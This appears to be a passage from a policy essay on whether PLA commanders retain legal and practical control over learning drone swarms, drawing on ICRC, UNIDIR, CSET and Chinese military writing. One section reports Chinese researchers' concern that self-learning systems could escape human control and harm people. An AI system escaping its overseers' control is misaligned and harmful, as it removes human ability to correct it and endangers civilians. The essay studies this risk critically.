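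This is the best reply to the argument that the commander lacks control, because a commander who knows the limits set on a swarm may be able to foresee its effects without foreseeing its maneuvers. The ICRC partly accepts the point. It says a commander can assess all possible strikes in advance, but only if strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings keep the number of possible outcomes small.

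Whether a learning swarm is indiscriminate "by nature", as the ICRC says complex ones would likely be, depends on whether people can use it lawfully in its normal or expected circumstances. The same swarm could therefore pass this test if a navy issues it only for defending ships at sea, but fail if an infantry brigade uses it.

A box limits only where a swarm can strike. A fighter pilot searching a box also has to judge whether each target is lawful. That judgment is easier for things that are military by nature, such as warships and radars, than for things that become targets only through their use. A truck carrying ammunition may be carrying refugees an hour later, while an anti-ship missile remains a military target throughout its flight. The ICRC reports that militaries mostly use today's autonomous weapons against targets that are military by nature, usually where there are no civilians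 and with an operator watching.

The table applies this to three launches of a swarm with the same learned tactics.

| Launch | What the commander can't foresee | What the commander can foresee | Is authorization control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defending a warship for ten minutes, far from other traffic | The formation, and which drone attacks which missile | The swarm will hit only incoming weapons | Yes |
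| Attacking radars in an empty desert for an hour, with a radio link | The order and direction of the attacks | Any strikes will fall in the desert, and an operator can stop them | Probably, while the link works |
| Attacking trucks in a town for two hours under jamming | Which trucks the swarm will attack, and who will be in them | The number of warheads and the farthest distance they can travel | No |

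The argument thus succeeds for the town and fails for the warship, although the commander can't foresee the tactics in either case.

### Soldiers also surprise their commanders

Another reply is that commanders routinely authorize people whose tactics they don't foresee. Suppose a brigade commander orders a company to capture a bridge by dawn, and the captain sends half the company across the river upstream in boats, which never occurred to the brigade commander. Nobody would say the brigade commander had lost control of the company. Many armies encourage this practice, called mission command, in which superiors set the aim and subordinates decide how to achieve it.

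But the captain and the brigade commander share a lot of context. The captain knows the army needs the bridge tomorrow and so won't blow it up, even if this isn't in the order. The Institute of Automation's policy acts on nineteen numbers, none of which represents what the army will need later. In 2020 UNIDIR considered it unreasonable to expect robots to carry out an order like "take that hill". Language models have since made it much easier for a machine to interpret such an order. They could pass on some of the missing context, but this would help only if the policy that flies the drones has learned to act on it.

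The captain can also refuse an unlawful order and may face a court-martial for carrying one out. This gives the captain a reason to respect the limits even in situations nobody rehearsed, whereas no court can punish a swarm. Control doesn't require this kind of responsibility, though. A handler can control a guard dog, which can't stand trial either, by staying close and calling it back, but not by letting it loose in a town for two hours.

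The most important difference is that the company contains other people who can judge each attack. If men climb out of a truck with their hands up, the soldier aiming at them has to decide whether to fire. A commander who sends a swarm has to make all such legal judgments before the launch, because the ICRC holds that people may not delegate them to a machine.

Some supporters of autonomous weapons reply that machines may obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. The ICRC calls this the wrong comparison and would instead compare people who choose their weapons' targets with people who let the weapons select them. This is a little unfair to the supporters, since soldiers also choose targets that their commanders never saw. But even a very accurate swarm doesn't supply the human judgment that the law requires.

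### Does rehearsal help?

Commanders learn what to expect from their troops by training with them, and could do the same with a swarm. PLA officers should have more chances to do so, because the PLA has made drone warfare part of its annual training requirements instead of holding occasional exercises, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026). An officer who has watched a swarm in fifty exercises may be able to predict quite accurately what it will do in the next one.

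In war, however, the enemy has good reason to create conditions the swarm has not trained for. If the swarm has trained only against radars in open fields, the enemy may park one beside a school. A company of soldiers would probably notice the difference and could ask for new orders, but a trained policy may treat the school as empty ground. UNIDIR (2021) warns that autonomous systems in combat will suffer failures that are inevitable and impossible to anticipate, because the data they collect there differ from the data used to develop and test them.

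Rehearsal is therefore most useful when someone can check shortly before launch that conditions still match those rehearsed, and when the mission ends before they change much.

### What worries Chinese experts

Chinese military writers have raised many of the same doubts. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study from Georgetown's CSET, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discuss barriers to developing and using military AI. People affiliated with the PLA or its universities wrote 20 of these, and people in the defense industry wrote 16. The most common affiliation was the National University of Defense Technology.

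The articles cover military AI in general, but many of their concerns apply directly to learned tactics. Some describe machine learning as a "black box" that is hard to explain or predict, and one warns that poor predictability will lead to more accidents and mistakes. Another warns that people may not be able to fully control AI systems. At least one author, concerned about control, called for restrictions on deploying military AI.

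The experts also worry that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation that might arise in a future war, that tests are expensive and can be dangerous, and that China lacks standards for them. China hasn't fought a war in more than four decades. Its exercises provide some data, but they lack the scale and intensity of combat, so a system trained on that data may behave differently in a real battle. According to experts at the Dalian Naval Academy, some military data still exist only on paper.

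The PLA has little recent combat data to check its simulators against, which weakens its case for relying on rehearsal. This shortage also helps explain the appeal of self-play, which needs no combat records.

The experts are concerned about civilian deaths, but also about attacks on friendly forces, accidental escalation and weapons that soldiers don't trust enough to use. Officers therefore have good military reasons, as well as legal ones, to want a predictable swarm.

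Bresnick's study gives examples of each concern but doesn't count how many authors share it, so it is harder to tell how common these views are. He chose the 59 articles because they discuss barriers, so they contain a lot of worries. His search also paired terms for AI with words such as "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", which would tend to find authors who think about escalation. He adds that the authors may not know about secret programs, and that censorship may have removed some criticism. Still, the authors were writing mainly for other Chinese specialists and had little reason to invent weaknesses. Most of them also appear to favor developing military AI despite the risks, so their caution is mainly about when and how to use it.

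### Two meanings of control

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) at the Beijing Institute of Technology consider groups of robots more directly in *Artificial Intelligence Security in Multiple-Unmanned System Cooperation*. They want the owner to keep the "control right" over the robots at all times, even when an enemy attacks their communications. They recommend encryption and two-way identity checks between the robots and their headquarters.

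These measures protect against hijacking, but a swarm that takes orders only from its owner can still fight in ways the owner didn't expect. Shi and colleagues also ask whether the direction of a group's self-learning will remain controllable, and call this a new challenge for the future.

One proposed remedy is to add imaginary enemies during training, which should make the robots more robust and less likely to learn the wrong things. But training against simulated enemies is also how swarms learn tactics that nobody programmed, so it may make a swarm harder to beat without making it easier to predict.

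Shi and colleagues also see a long-term risk that such systems will escape human control and harm people. They consider harm from machines that think for themselves a distant possibility, and suggest teaching such machines cooperation and altruism early on. They don't explain how to check whether the machines have learned either. In the same article, they urge China to lead in military uses of cooperating robots.

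### Speed or caution

The strongest military argument for delegation is that people are slow and radio links fail. If an officer needs five seconds to check each target, approving one target for each of 96 drones takes eight minutes. In that time, a drone flying at 30 meters per second covers more than 14 km.

The experts in Bresnick's study disagree about how to deal with communications failures. Some want to give drones more autonomy so they depend less on communications links, while others want more stable networks with shorter delays. More autonomy lets the drones continue an attack when the links fail, but the commander can no longer intervene. Better networks could preserve the commander's control if they survive enemy jamming.

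The PLA's push for intelligentized warfare aims to delegate battlefield decisions to AI and allow strikes with minimal human oversight, according to CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways*, which summarizes an article in The Diplomat. The article covers research on lethal swarms for urban warfare, particularly in a conflict over Taiwan. Authorization provides the least control in cities, where civilians are close by and many targets are military only because of how somebody is using them. But the summary is an outside reading of PLA-linked research and doesn't establish what orders the PLA would give in a war.

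The PLA's official newspaper, PLA Daily, has also published articles enthusiastic about AI and large numbers of drones. In September 2025 the military author Chai Shan wrote there that air warfare will "ultimately and inevitably" become intelligentized, according to The Washington Times (2026). The US Air Force think tank that translated the article said it had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". McCauley's *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* analyzes another PLA Daily article, from March 17, 2026, on "winning by quantity" in swarm operations. These articles don't show that the PLA would accept tactics nobody had approved, since scripted drones can also be used in large numbers.

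In 2022, China proposed at the United Nations to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It described these as weapons that are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout their task, cannot be stopped, are indiscriminate, and can learn beyond human expectations.

### Tactics that no superior approved

The PLA traditionally makes decisions at high levels, and commanders share authority with political officers and Communist Party committees. Since about 2015, Chinese military media have complained of the "five incapables", meaning some officers can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Small Wars Journal reports that the PLA's ground force lacks combat experience and the ability to practice mission command. In February 2026, PLA Daily was still calling for realistic training so that staff could quickly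 understand a commander's intent in wartime, according to Jamestown's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal*.

These weaknesses make the comparison between swarms and human units less helpful for the PLA, because it assumes that superiors trust subordinates to choose their own tactics. A PLA general who doesn't trust a captain to improvise has no obvious reason to let a neural network do it. The general may also expect to approve a detailed plan for the coming fight, but a trained swarm comes with test results and a list of limits instead.

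Yet the same lack of trust could make a swarm attractive. A Small Wars Journal article argues that the ground force is turning to uncrewed systems and AI to make up for its inexperience, including its difficulty in planning quickly around a commander's intent. A swarm also suits centralized command in one respect, because headquarters can choose the policy and load it onto every drone without any captain reinterpreting the order. But headquarters has then approved only the training and the test results, and the swarm's tactics still depend on what the enemy does.

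The library of behaviors that UNIDIR describes offers a compromise. Headquarters could train several policies, freeze them, study each one and name it, for example, "screen" or "encircle". A commander would choose from the approved list, much as soldiers follow standard operating procedures. This would fit the PLA's habits better than a single policy that could use any tactic it had learned. But it would lose some of the benefit of learning because, UNIDIR warns, a library works poorly in situations that call for a behavior it doesn't contain.
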